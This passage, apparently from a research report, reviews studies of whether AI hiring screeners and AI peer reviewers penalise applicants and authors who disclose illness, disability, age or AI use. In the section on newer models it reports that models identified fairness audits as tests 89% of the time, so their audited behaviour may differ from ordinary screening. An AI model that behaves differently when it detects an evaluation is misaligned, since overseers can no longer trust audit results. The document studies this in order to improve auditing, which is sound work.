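Under the second rule the weakest applicant gains 40 points by omission, so the rule protects applicants who withhold bad news but still penalises those who disclose it. The third rule matches a bonus scheme that Leemann and colleagues describe, in which the insurer automatically drops any optional fact that would not lower the customer's premium. The third rule is also truthful, and the employer's scores are no less accurate than under the second, because applicants with bad news were already withholding it. Under both rules the employer gives up acting on bad news that applicants may withhold.

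That is no loss in the case of the woman's past illness, since the employer had no good use for the information. Even the third rule may not protect her enough, because healthy applicants can still score 75 by volunteering that they are healthy, while she stays at 71. If the law or fairness forbids counting health history at all, the screener has to ignore good news about it as well as bad.

The same rule could be dangerous for the burglary conviction. If the job involves keys to other people's homes, the 12-point overvaluation is a risk to householders, who never agreed to let applicants omit such facts. An employer that may lawfully ask about the conviction should ask directly and require an answer, and keep the optional questions for facts it doesn't need to know.

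## Do screeners mark down applicants who disclose?

The view that applicants gain by staying silent predicts a penalty for disclosure, while the view that screeners read silence as bad news predicts almost none. The most direct tests concern disability, and most used models that have since been replaced. In 2026, Sharma and Molamohammadi wrote that disability bias in AI hiring "remains underexamined".

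### Three answers to a question about disability

Many employers ask applicants about disability on a form separate from the CV. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim tested how language models use the answer. Each prompt presented three candidates who differed only in their answer: one reported a past or present disability, one reported none, and one declined to answer. The prompt described their qualifications as similar, and the model had to select one.

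The experiment covered 320 first names and 16 occupations, from cashier to financial manager, in which people with and without disabilities work at similar rates. Kamruzzaman and Kim worded the instruction three ways, shuffled the candidates and collected about 102,000 samples. They tested five small models from around 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5.

All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often, and the pattern held in every occupation. The published chi-squared statistics, which measure how far the choices depart from an even split, indicate how strong the preference was. If a model makes N choices and picks the three candidates in shares p₁, p₂ and p₃, the statistic is

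χ² = 3N × [(p₁ − 1/3)² + (p₂ − 1/3)² + (p₃ − 1/3)²].

The statistic for Qwen2.5 is 128,000. If the 102,000 samples are per model, as the size of the statistics implies, Qwen2.5 must have chosen the candidate without a disability about 85% of the time. The same calculation gives about 79% for GPT-4o-mini, between 67% and 74% for Llama 3.2 and Mistral, and between 49% and 65% for Gemma 2. A model with no preference would choose each candidate 33% of the time.

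Whether an honest disabled applicant would do better to disclose or decline to answer depended on the model. Llama 3.2 and Mistral more often chose the candidate who declined to answer than the one who reported a disability, so with those models she would do better to decline. GPT-4o-mini chose the silent candidate least often, so with that model she would do better to disclose. With every model, declining to answer did worse than saying "no" (a silence penalty).

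GPT-4o-mini's ranking fits neither view well. A reader who assumes the worst should rate a refusal about as low as an admission, but this model rated it lower. It may have treated the refusal as evasive or given the disclosing candidate credit for adding diversity. In two further experiments, where all the candidates reported a disability and differed in gender or race, the models' explanations for their choices often included diversity.

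The models' explanations in the main experiment relied on assumptions that the profiles didn't support. Mistral, for example, inferred that a candidate without a disability had built his career without needing accommodations and would be more adaptable and self-assured. A deaf programmer judged this way would lose points for needing captions that the employer has to provide.

The screener could see that the candidate who declined had refused to answer a question. Kamruzzaman and Kim did not test a form without the question, so their results do not show how a screener treats an applicant who never mentions a disability because nobody asked.

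### Leaving achievements off a CV

An earlier experiment came closer to that situation. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) compared a real computer-science student's CV with six versions that each added a disability-related leadership award, scholarship, panel appearance and student organization membership. One version referred to disability in general, and the other five referred to depression, autism, blindness, deafness and cerebral palsy respectively. Some of the researchers had heard the advice to "leave off" such items.

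The longer CVs showed more achievement, so a fair screener should have preferred them. GPT-4 ranked each pair ten times for a research job and was biased against the longer CVs. The extra length does not explain this result, because in the researchers' checks GPT-4 did not penalize extra awards unrelated to disability. An applicant who followed the advice would have gained by hiding her successes. The bias is a disclosure penalty in the strict sense, because the applicant did not deny having a disability in either CV.

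The bias shrank when Glazko and colleagues used a customized version of GPT-4 instructed to avoid prejudice against disabled people and to apply principles of disability justice. The study covers one CV, one job and one model that is now old, so it shows that such a penalty has existed but is weak evidence of its present size.

Glazko and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which Veldanda and colleagues asked early versions of Claude, Bard and GPT whether a résumé suited a type of job. The study found limited bias based on pregnancy and political views, and none based on race or gender.

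More recent models still produce prejudiced language about disabled candidates. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate. The researchers found at least one of eight kinds of harmful language in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates. In one conversation, a manager worried that parents might be unsure about a blind teacher. But some of the eight kinds, such as calling someone inspirational or crediting them with extraordinary abilities because of a disability, could accompany a favourable decision. The study did not compare selection rates, so it cannot show whether disclosure made these candidates less likely to be hired.

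### Forced choices can create gaps

Kamruzzaman and Kim instructed models to select one candidate, which may have exaggerated the preference they measured. Suppose a model would score the silent applicant at 71.0 and the disclosing one at 70.9. If it always picks the applicant with the higher score, the disclosing applicant loses every time, which looks like total exclusion. But both would go forward if the model scored them separately against a cutoff of 68.

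For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and varied only a section of additional information, which could hint at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open models then made 41,717 comparisons between pairs of résumés. When the models had to pick a winner between an Anglo candidate and another candidate, the other candidate won only 39% as often. The gap disappeared when the instructions allowed ties, and seven of the nine models then declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons. When models scored the same résumés one at a time, any common effect of ethnic background was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100.

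Much of the apparent preference came from the order of the candidates, because models forced to choose one overwhelmingly picked the first. Roy and colleagues also found that order significantly changed which résumé a model selected.

When the models had to choose between a résumé and a copy without its section of additional information, Chen and Xiao found that they picked the fuller version about 59% to 65% of the time, whichever background the section suggested. An applicant who cuts a section may therefore gain points for hiding a fact but lose points for a thinner résumé.

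These findings weaken the disability result but don't overturn it. Kamruzzaman and Kim shuffled their candidates, so a preference for the first one cannot explain why all five models favoured people without disabilities. The direction of that preference is credible, but we cannot convert its size into points, because an 85% selection rate could come from a difference of one point or twenty.

Forced choices occur in hiring. An employer with one interview slot may ask a model to rank two equally good applicants without ties, and a preference of a fraction of a point would then decide who gets the interview. The same preference would rarely matter to an employer that interviews everyone above a cutoff.

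Unintended changes in presentation can also affect the results of omission tests. In Chen and Xiao's experiment with reworded résumés, merely adding redundant summary sentences reversed about a quarter of one small model's comparisons. Deleting a sentence about illness also changes a résumé's length and flow. A sound test would therefore delete a harmless sentence of similar length from a separate copy, and count only the difference between the effects of the two deletions as the effect of hiding the illness.

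### Newer models and applicants' names

Most of the evidence on current models concerns race and gender, which researchers signal through applicants' names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name. For each profile separately, the models were asked whether the candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for real US job postings.

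GPT-3.5 (2023) accepted candidates with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured candidates with Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap reversed in GPT-4o-mini and was close to zero in GPT-5.4-mini.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reached a similar conclusion with more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, loans and medical triage, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups showed a gap that was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In the rankings, appearing first in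 the list had an effect comparable to or larger than any group difference.

Current models may still mark down applicants who disclose an illness, even though the penalty measured in name audits has shrunk or reversed across generations of models. Developers have had years to respond to published name audits, and nobody defends treating a name as evidence of ability. A model might treat an illness, a conviction or a reported error as relevant, and for some jobs that would be justified. Still, the change in the name penalty makes results from 2024 a poor guide to the size of any disclosure penalty today.

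They also suggest that repeating Kamruzzaman and Kim's experiment on current models might reveal little. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, the models ranked otherwise identical candidates equal every time, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A tie in an obvious test may not predict how the same models treat a disabled applicant among hundreds of others in ordinary screening.

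To disguise their test, Vohra and Ravikiran also presented candidates of visibly different quality together, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and position. When asked openly about these requests, the models identified them as fairness tests only 2% of the time. Researchers could rotate the three answers about disability in the same way. They could also plant known gaps in the results, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, to see how small a penalty the method can detect. Their method reliably recovered planted gaps of 0.25 or more, but not the smaller ones that were in dispute.

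Bias also depends on the setting. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) started from tests in which instructions against bias had almost eliminated gaps between groups, then added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared in models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning contained neutral justifications and no sign of this bias.

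Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal processing. To find a direction that represents gender, for example, they averaged a model's internal activity separately for applications with male and female names and used the difference. While the model read a new application, they shifted its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The remaining gaps were typically under 1% and always below 2.5%.

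In principle, the same method could neutralize a mention of illness, though the researchers tried it only for race and gender. An employer would need access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models do not usually provide. The method would also be unsuitable for facts that the employer ought to consider.

### Facts that raise an applicant's chances

Disclosing a fact that sounds unfavorable can also help an applicant. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* by Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), four small open models decided whether to admit artificial applicants to 60 US colleges. The 30,000 profiles reproduced real relationships between family income, grades and activities. Some applicants qualified for an application fee waiver because of low income, and some would be the first in their family to attend college.

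Both facts raised the chance of admission, even when the researchers controlled for academic performance. Llama 3.1 rejected almost everyone. For the other three models, eligibility for a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by between 1.86 and 5.87 when the prompt did not state the college's exact acceptance rate. The smallest increase would raise a 15% chance of admission to about 25%, and the largest would raise it to about 51%. Gemma 2 admitted 27% of the poorest applicants with top academic records to the most selective colleges, more than four times its rate for the richest applicants with similar records.

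The models responded much less to indirect signs of hardship. Moving up one income band by postcode raised the odds of admission by only 3% to 8%. A poor applicant who relied on her address to show her circumstances would therefore have gained almost nothing. When the models had to give a short justification with each decision, the effects of fee waivers and family background generally weakened but kept the same direction.

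These comparisons cover applicants with and without a hardship, but no profile left the answer blank. If a model treats a blank like a "no", an applicant who hides her hardship loses a large advantage. Some applicants would probably make this mistake, just as some disadvantaged students withheld test scores that would have helped them. But college admissions may be unusual, because many colleges openly weigh achievements against an applicant's circumstances. Employers rarely promise to do this, and a model trained on text about both admissions and hiring may have learned the difference.

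### Approval in principle and decisions in practice

Asking a model what it thinks of a group of applicants takes much less work than testing how it treats them. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether candidates with employment gaps perform as well in a job as those without. They put the claim in 12 languages, in both positive and negative forms. Scores ranged from +2 for full support of candidates with gaps to −2 for full opposition.

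Every model supported the candidates with gaps on average, with scores from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2. But DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 leaned slightly against the claim that such candidates perform as well as others, and their scores were positive only because they leaned more strongly against the claim that such candidates perform worse. The woman with the 14-month gap could therefore face a screener that rejects the claim that people like her perform worse without accepting that she is equally good.

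Results on age give a stronger reason to distrust such answers. All ten models in *BiasLab* rejected the claim that organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and nine leaned towards older workers overall. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested decisions instead, giving ten open models a vacancy and two candidates and asking which to call back. They changed one candidate's graduation year to suggest an age under 35 or over 45. All ten models called back the older version less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

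The two studies show that approval in principle is weak evidence of equal treatment. A model could answer yes when asked whether people with career gaps perform well, and still give the woman 64 when she mentions illness and 71 when she doesn't. The studies do not prove that any single model contradicts itself, because they used different models, although several came from the same developers.

Age is also easy for an honest applicant to leave out, since she doesn't have to put a graduation year on her CV. Bone and colleagues always included one, so their experiment does not show whether removing it would help, or whether the models would treat a missing year as a sign of age.

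There appear to be no experiments that measure how current models score applicants who disclose a criminal record, caring duties or an illness behind a career gap. None of the studies above covers an admitted mistake such as the nurse's dosing error. The disability results are the closest evidence for the woman's case, because the definition in Kamruzzaman and Kim's prompts included past conditions such as cancer. They are a poor guide to the burglary conviction and the dosing error, where a model has to weigh a possible risk to others or credit someone for honesty.

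### When many employers share a bias

If many employers use models with similar biases, the same disclosure can lose an applicant every job she applies for, not just one. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a screener will reject the woman for mentioning her illness, and she applies to ten employers. If the screeners' decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject her for this reason is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same model and it gives the same result each time, the chance is one in five. In that case, she has much more to gain from leaving the illness out.

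Real models fall between these extremes. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models called her back less than half the time. If each model had an independent 50% chance of rejecting her, this would happen to about 1% of candidates. The exclusion rate was 5.6% with the base versions of the models, which had only learned from large amounts of text, and 17.3% with the finished versions of the same models, which had further training to follow instructions and give useful answers.

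The finished models agreed more mainly because they gave more weight to job titles, skills and degrees, so they tended to reject the same poorly matched candidates. Shared biases accounted for less of this increase but still affected who was excluded. The rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones, and it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of age, race and gender. The further training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates.

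Human employers' biases vary more. Bone and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which discrimination against Black applicants differed greatly from one US employer to another, so a person whom one employer treated unfairly had a better chance elsewhere. They suggest that regulators measure how closely the biases of different employers' models match, because an employer that checks only its own model cannot tell whether other models share its biases.

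The five models Kamruzzaman and Kim tested all favored people without disabilities, but they differed on whether declining to answer was better than disclosing. If employers screened with these models, a disabled applicant would be at a disadvantage with any of them, and her best honest answer would depend on which one the employer used.

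## Do AI reviewers mark down authors who admit using AI?

The disclosure penalty is easier to isolate in scientific peer review than in hiring. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, requires every paper submitted for 2027 to include a section on how the authors used AI. A researcher can rewrite that section and leave the rest of the paper unchanged, whereas removing mention of a disability from a CV may also mean removing an award. Because every paper has the section, the rating can depend on what the authors write there but not on whether they included it.

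An honest author can still understate how much AI did. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI's part in designing experiments, implementing methods and interpreting results, but only recommends disclosing help with editing code or improving readability. If an AI agent wrote the code and ran the analysis, the author could truthfully write that AI "assisted with the experiments", and readers could not tell whether it fixed a few bugs or did most of the work. The conference's optional sample text makes understating harder because it also lists the tasks for which the authors did not use AI. Understating carries some risk, since ICLR's 2026 policy names rejection without review as a possible consequence of breaking the disclosure rules.

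### Nine statements on the same papers

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 randomly drawn ICLR 2027 submissions and replaced only the text of the AI-use section. They wrote nine statements:

- One said that the authors used no AI.
- Three described AI as an assistant, with writing, with code, or with research tasks such as analysing results.
- One said that an AI agent planned and ran the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step. Three variants named the agent's model as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.
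- One said that AI did all the work, from the ideas to the text.

Six AI reviewers rated the papers from 0 to 10, in steps of two. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google, each of which either gave only a rating or wrote a review first. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible rating and writes no text. Each reviewer read every version assigned to it twice, which produced 23,652 reviews in all.

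Leysen and colleagues found no significant penalty for admitting AI help with writing, code or research. Average scores differed from those with the no-AI statement by −0.07 to +0.13 points. Given the statistical uncertainty, a penalty could be as large as 0.21 points.

The table shows how much the two strongest statements changed the language models' average ratings, compared with the statement that the authors used no AI.

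| Reviewer | Research agent, rating alone | Research agent, after a review | AI did everything, rating alone | AI did everything, after a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

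All six reviewers significantly penalized the claim that AI did everything. Only Sonnet, Argon and Jev, whose most likely rating fell by 0.11 points, significantly penalized the research agent. All five language models penalized the agent less when they wrote a review first.

These figures compare two explicit statements, so they don't quite measure the disclosure penalty as defined earlier. A researcher who used an agent would be lying if she wrote that she used no AI, but she could honestly give a vaguer account. None of the nine statements was an account of this kind, true of agent-run work but incomplete. The results still suggest what she could gain from one. A reader who took "assisted with the experiments" to mean ordinary help would probably treat her paper like those with the research-help statement, which were not measurably marked down.

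The experiment has other limits. It described each level of AI use in only one way, so the reviewers may have reacted to the wording as much as to the AI's role. The agent statement was plainer than most real ones, and the statement that AI did everything was the only admission of AI use that did not say the authors took responsibility for the paper. The language models ran at low reasoning effort, and most did no reasoning when they gave only a rating. None of the reviewers was an OpenAI model.

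### How a small penalty becomes a rejection

To see how a drop of half a point on a ten-point scale would affect decisions, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where one AI reviewer rates all the papers and the top 27.4% are accepted, the same rate as at ICLR 2026. Every paper starts with the no-AI statement. Then one accepted paper at a time switches to the agent statement while all the others keep the no-AI statement. AI reviewers sometimes change their rating when they reread an identical paper, so the researchers counted only the rejections beyond those that rereading alone would cause.

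When Sonnet gave only a rating, the agent statement raised the share of accepted papers it rejected by 18 percentage points. The increase was 16 points for Argon, or 8 if it wrote a review first, and 13 for Jev's most likely rating. These estimates are rough, and Sonnet's could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 33 points. Sonnet's average rating fell less than half as much as Argon's, so the average penalty is a poor guide to the number of rejections.

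When Argon gave ratings alone, the agent statement lowered its rating for 44 papers, raised it for 8 and left the other 95 unchanged. The drop of 0.48 is therefore an average over many papers that lost nothing and some that lost a point or more. A lower rating leads to rejection only if the paper was close enough to the cutoff.

The fineness of the scale matters even more. Besides Jev's most likely rating, Leysen and colleagues calculated its expected rating, the average of all possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Jev gives a paper a 60% chance of deserving an 8 and a 40% chance of deserving a 6. The most likely rating is 8 and the expected rating is

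0.60 × 8 + 0.40 × 6 = 7.2.

If the agent statement shifts the probabilities to 55% for an 8 and 45% for a 6, the most likely rating is still 8, but the expected rating falls to 7.1. With a cutoff of 7.15, the paper gets in on its most likely rating but not on its expected rating.

In the experiment, the agent statement lowered Jev's expected rating for 144 of the 150 papers, by 0.44 points on average. Many accepted papers lay just above the cutoff, and the statement raised the rejection rate among accepted papers by 77 percentage points. As a hypothetical example, if accepted papers were spread evenly over the 0.57 points above the cutoff, lowering every rating by 0.44 would put 77% of them below it. The same reviews can therefore lead to the rejection of few papers or most of them, depending on how the conference turns reviews into decisions.

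How much disclosure hurts an author's ranking also depends on what other authors do. If every author disclosed and lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change. But anyone who then understated her use of AI would move ahead of the rest, so authors would still be tempted to understate it. The simulation covers a single author who discloses agent use among authors who report no AI. Leysen and colleagues read the original statements of 160 papers and found 24 that described agent-like work, so authors who disclose such work are still a minority.

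AI reviews reach the people who decide which papers to accept, though no major conference leaves that decision to one AI reviewer. Leysen and colleagues report that the AAAI-26 conference attached an AI review to each of 22,977 papers for its senior committee members to read.

### Reasonable doubt or bias

Arguably, the AI reviewers were right to lower the ratings, because a reviewer cannot rerun the experiments and an AI agent may have made mistakes that the paper does not reveal. Suppose a reviewer would give a paper 8 if its experiments are sound and 3 if they contain a hidden error. If 10% of human-run experiments and 20% of agent-run experiments contain such an error, the papers deserve average ratings of 7.5 and 7.0 respectively. A difference of ten percentage points in hidden errors would therefore justify a discount about as large as Argon's.

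Leysen and colleagues reply that the AI reviewers applied this doubt to papers whose experiments they had just read, without checking anything. They think doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence, code and data more closely, and that lowering a rating for the disclosure alone is a bias. They ask whether a paper should lose points because a master's student collected the data instead of the principal investigator. Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers so that identity cannot sway them, and Leysen and colleagues think the same reasoning may apply to the tools authors used.

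The reply does not show that the discount is statistically wrong, because the experiment did not measure how often agent-run research contains hidden errors. But the ratings are hard to explain as a careful estimate of that risk. Flash took off 4.12 points for AI authorship when it gave only a rating, but 0.51 when it first wrote a review of the same paper. When Argon gave only ratings, it penalized papers almost as heavily when the authors had reviewed every step of the agent's work as when an AI had done everything. Jev's expected rating fell by 0.73 points when the statement named ChatGPT as the agent and by 0.31 when it named Gemini.

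The comparison with hiding authors' names is also relevant even if the doubt has some basis. Conferences choose not to let reviewers use an author's reputation, even though it may predict the quality of her work.

Evidence from real reviews gives only limited support for the doubt. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, using software to estimate how much of each text a language model had written. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, human-written reviews gave papers with substantial AI text an average rating of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for the others. But the study measured detected AI text rather than admitted use, and these papers may have been weaker in ways that reviewers could see, which would lower their ratings with or without a disclosure statement.

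Sharma and colleagues also tested whether AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers. The reviews seemed to at first, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for paper quality.

### Keeping the statement from the reviewer

Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences consider requiring the AI-use statement but hiding it from an AI reviewer. Nothing authors write in the statement could then change their rating, which would make the reviewer truthful in that narrow sense. Readers of the published paper would still learn how much the AI did. Hiding the statement works only if the rest of the paper does not give the same information, and a few papers in the experiment mentioned AI use elsewhere. It would also be wrong for a reviewer that decides which experiments need extra checks, unless the conference checks every paper equally.

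In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) make the narrower proposal that disclosures of language help be hidden during review, because an author who discloses that AI translated her paper may reveal that she is not a native English speaker.

Publishers could also tell reviewers not to penalize disclosure. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, examined 15 policy documents from 10 publishers, conferences and other organizations. Only Wiley stated that using AI to prepare a manuscript is not grounds for rejection, and it did so in its guidelines for authors, not reviewers. None of the ten explained how a reviewer should weigh a disclosure or offered a complaint procedure for authors who think disclosing hurt them. Li wants all three protections, along with guidance for every level of AI use that would let reviewers lower a rating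 only if they name a specific problem with the work. Such a rule would be easy to add to a model's instructions, but Leysen and colleagues did not test whether it would remove the penalty.

### How human readers react

Hiding a statement of AI use from an AI reviewer helps less if human reviewers see it and react the same way. No study appears to have tested how such a statement alone affects human reviewers' ratings, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of readers and texts.

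Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, compared people and models. They showed 1,970 people a human-written news article, and for some of them added a line saying that AI tools had helped create it. Readers who saw the line gave slightly lower ratings. Two small models also lowered their ratings, GPT-4o-mini by 0.112 points and Qwen2.5 by 0.133 on a seven-point scale.

That penalty is about 2% of the scale, and the label mentions only assistance. Leysen and colleagues found no penalty for assistance, but their experiment could have failed to detect one of this size. The older models may also have inferred more from the vague label than today's reviewers infer from a precise statement.

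Without the AI disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated the article higher when its author was Black than when the author was Asian, and Qwen2.5 rated it higher when the author was a woman than when the author was a man. These gaps largely disappeared when the article included the disclosure, so disclosing AI use lowered the favoured authors' ratings more. Cheong and colleagues found no such difference among human readers.

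Other experiments found that disclosing AI use lowers people's opinion of the author as well as the text. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), readers who learned that AI had edited a text credited its writer with less ownership of it. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less because others saw their conduct as less legitimate.

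*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) summarizes those experiments but reports the opposite result for scientific abstracts. Its 69 readers had some background in machine learning or related subjects. One group was told whether each abstract was written by a person, generated by a model, or written by a person and edited by a model. The other group had to guess, and did no better than chance. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the edited abstracts was 0.83 among informed readers and 0.28 among those who guessed. When informed readers saw all three versions of an abstract, 55% chose the edited one.

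The two results need not conflict. The readers who guessed were looking for signs of AI, so the experiment compares disclosure with suspicion. An ordinary author who says nothing may arouse no suspicion. The University of Michigan's *most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* describes experiments with more than 1,300 people, most of whom did not consider that a message might come from AI unless the researchers raised the possibility. Readers penalized messages they knew to be AI-generated. If reviewers behave similarly, authors who say nothing avoid the penalty where nobody asks about AI, but a mandatory section makes every reviewer consider whether AI was used.

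Once people are thinking about AI, even a truthful denial may not fully reassure them. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), 491 people in the UK could pay to destroy the earnings of others who had completed five counting tasks, with or without a language model's help. Participants destroyed 36% of the earnings of workers they could see had used the model on every task, and 32% when workers reported this themselves. For workers who had not used it at all, they destroyed 10% when they could see this and 12% when they had only the workers' word. Participants therefore punished heavy use slightly less when workers admitted it, but did not fully believe claims of no use. The workers did not have the option of saying nothing.

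### Admitted limitations

Authors also admit weaknesses in the research itself. Many papers have a limitations section, which conferences encourage. An author who leaves out a weakness may hope nobody notices it.

Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, compared reviews of 500 papers with the limitations their authors had listed. Reviews by GPT-4o overlapped with those lists 4.5 times as much as human reviews did. The three other models they tried also repeated authors' limitations more than people did. An author who admits a serious flaw to such a reviewer is likely to see it in the review, and the flaw is more likely to go unnoticed if she leaves it out.

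Authors can also exploit this by choosing which weaknesses to admit. Ye and colleagues describe an author who admits that her paper lacks an experiment she can easily run. She runs it during review and has the answer ready when the model raises the point. Her admission is true, but it focuses the review on a minor problem.

The study measured what the reviews discussed, not whether the admissions lowered the ratings. A model could repeat a limitation and still credit the author for stating it. To measure any penalty, researchers would have to remove the limitations from some copies of each paper and compare the ratings. They should preferably use current models, since those in the study date from 2024.

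### The gap between use and disclosure

Authors appear to disclose only a small fraction of their AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had policies on AI use, nearly all of which required disclosure. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% in early 2025, when the estimated share of AI-generated text was about 40 times as high.

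Not all of this gap is strategic omission. He and Bu suggest that some authors do not know the rules or are unsure when they apply, while others fear harsher reviews and damage to their reputation. Their method also cannot distinguish corrected sentences from generated ones, and several publishers exempt grammar and spelling tools from disclosure. The 40-to-1 ratio therefore overstates how often authors break a rule.

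Disclosure is much more common at computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an AI-use statement in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and 96.5% of those statements mentioned editing. Only 16.1% mentioned code and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data, though the computer scientists they surveyed thought both much more important to disclose than editing. Authors may have used AI more often for editing. But 95 papers contained an identical statement that AI had helped only with language and had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design, so some authors evidently copied safe wording instead of describing how they had used AI.

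The statements were more varied in Leysen and colleagues' sample from ICLR 2027, where the section is mandatory. Of the 160 papers, 61 reported only help with writing and similar tasks, and none reported using no AI. Authors may have been more candid because the question was detailed, or they may have had more AI use to report.

Conferences could check the statements with AI-text detectors, but authors would adapt to that too. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models authors who choose how much work to give an AI and how much effort to spend removing signs of it. The paper proves that an imperfect detector can lead some authors to use AI more. Removing the signs of AI also removes some of the text's faults, which can make it worth giving the AI more of the work. Other authors use less AI to avoid detection, which makes their papers worse.

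## Can a screener tell what was left out?

Leaving out a fact helps an applicant only if the screener neither infers it from the rest of the application nor counts its absence against her. A screener could infer the woman's illness from other things she wrote, or it could mark her down for leaving the gap unexplained, even if it doesn't suspect illness in particular. Models are often good at inferring omitted facts when the text contains clues. The evidence on how they treat the omission itself is less direct, but it suggests that they often give it little weight.

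### Recovering a trait from a résumé

Some public employers remove names and nationalities from applications to hide applicants' backgrounds from screeners. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Changes, Big Impact* that models could still identify ethnicity from anonymized résumés, mainly from the languages applicants listed. An employer can easily delete a list of languages, so Chen and Xiao tested whether the remaining prose would still reveal applicants' backgrounds.

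They made 31 versions of each of their 20 Sydney résumés. One had no ethnic clues. The other 30 covered the study's five ethnic backgrounds with three strengths of clue and two wordings of each, which gives

20 × (1 + 5 × 3 × 2) = 620 résumés.

Every résumé listed English as the only language. The clues were details such as community work, activities and interests. The nine open models read each résumé without a job description and either named one of the five backgrounds or answered "cannot determine".

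The models named the right background 75.7% of the time. Random guessing among the five backgrounds would be right 20% of the time, or 16.7% if "cannot determine" counted as a sixth choice. With explicit clues, every model was always right. With faint clues, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. A model can do worse than chance by declining to answer or by favouring the wrong group.

Faint clues test omission more fairly than explicit ones, which come close to stating the fact. But ethnic background can show in many lines of a résumé, while a past illness may leave only a gap between two dates, so the 75.7% does not estimate how often a screener would infer the woman's illness.

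### Recovering health, religion and money troubles

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested facts closer to hers. An AI assistant with access to a user's stored records replied to routine messages, such as a request for hotel preferences. Three of the records pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism or debt. A second model read only the reply and guessed up to three private facts about the user, without a list to choose from.

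The table shows results for an assistant instructed not to overshare. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of five replies gave the fact away. For the guesses, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the second model named the same fact when the assistant had no sensitive records.

| Assistant | Reply names the fact | Second model guesses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
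| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The assistants gave facts away by mentioning needs that the task didn't require. A request for low-sodium food suggested high blood pressure, and a wish to be back before sundown on Friday suggested Judaism. An assistant that writes an applicant's covering letter could expose her in the same way. If it adds that she would welcome a gradual return to full-time hours, a reader may guess why she was away.

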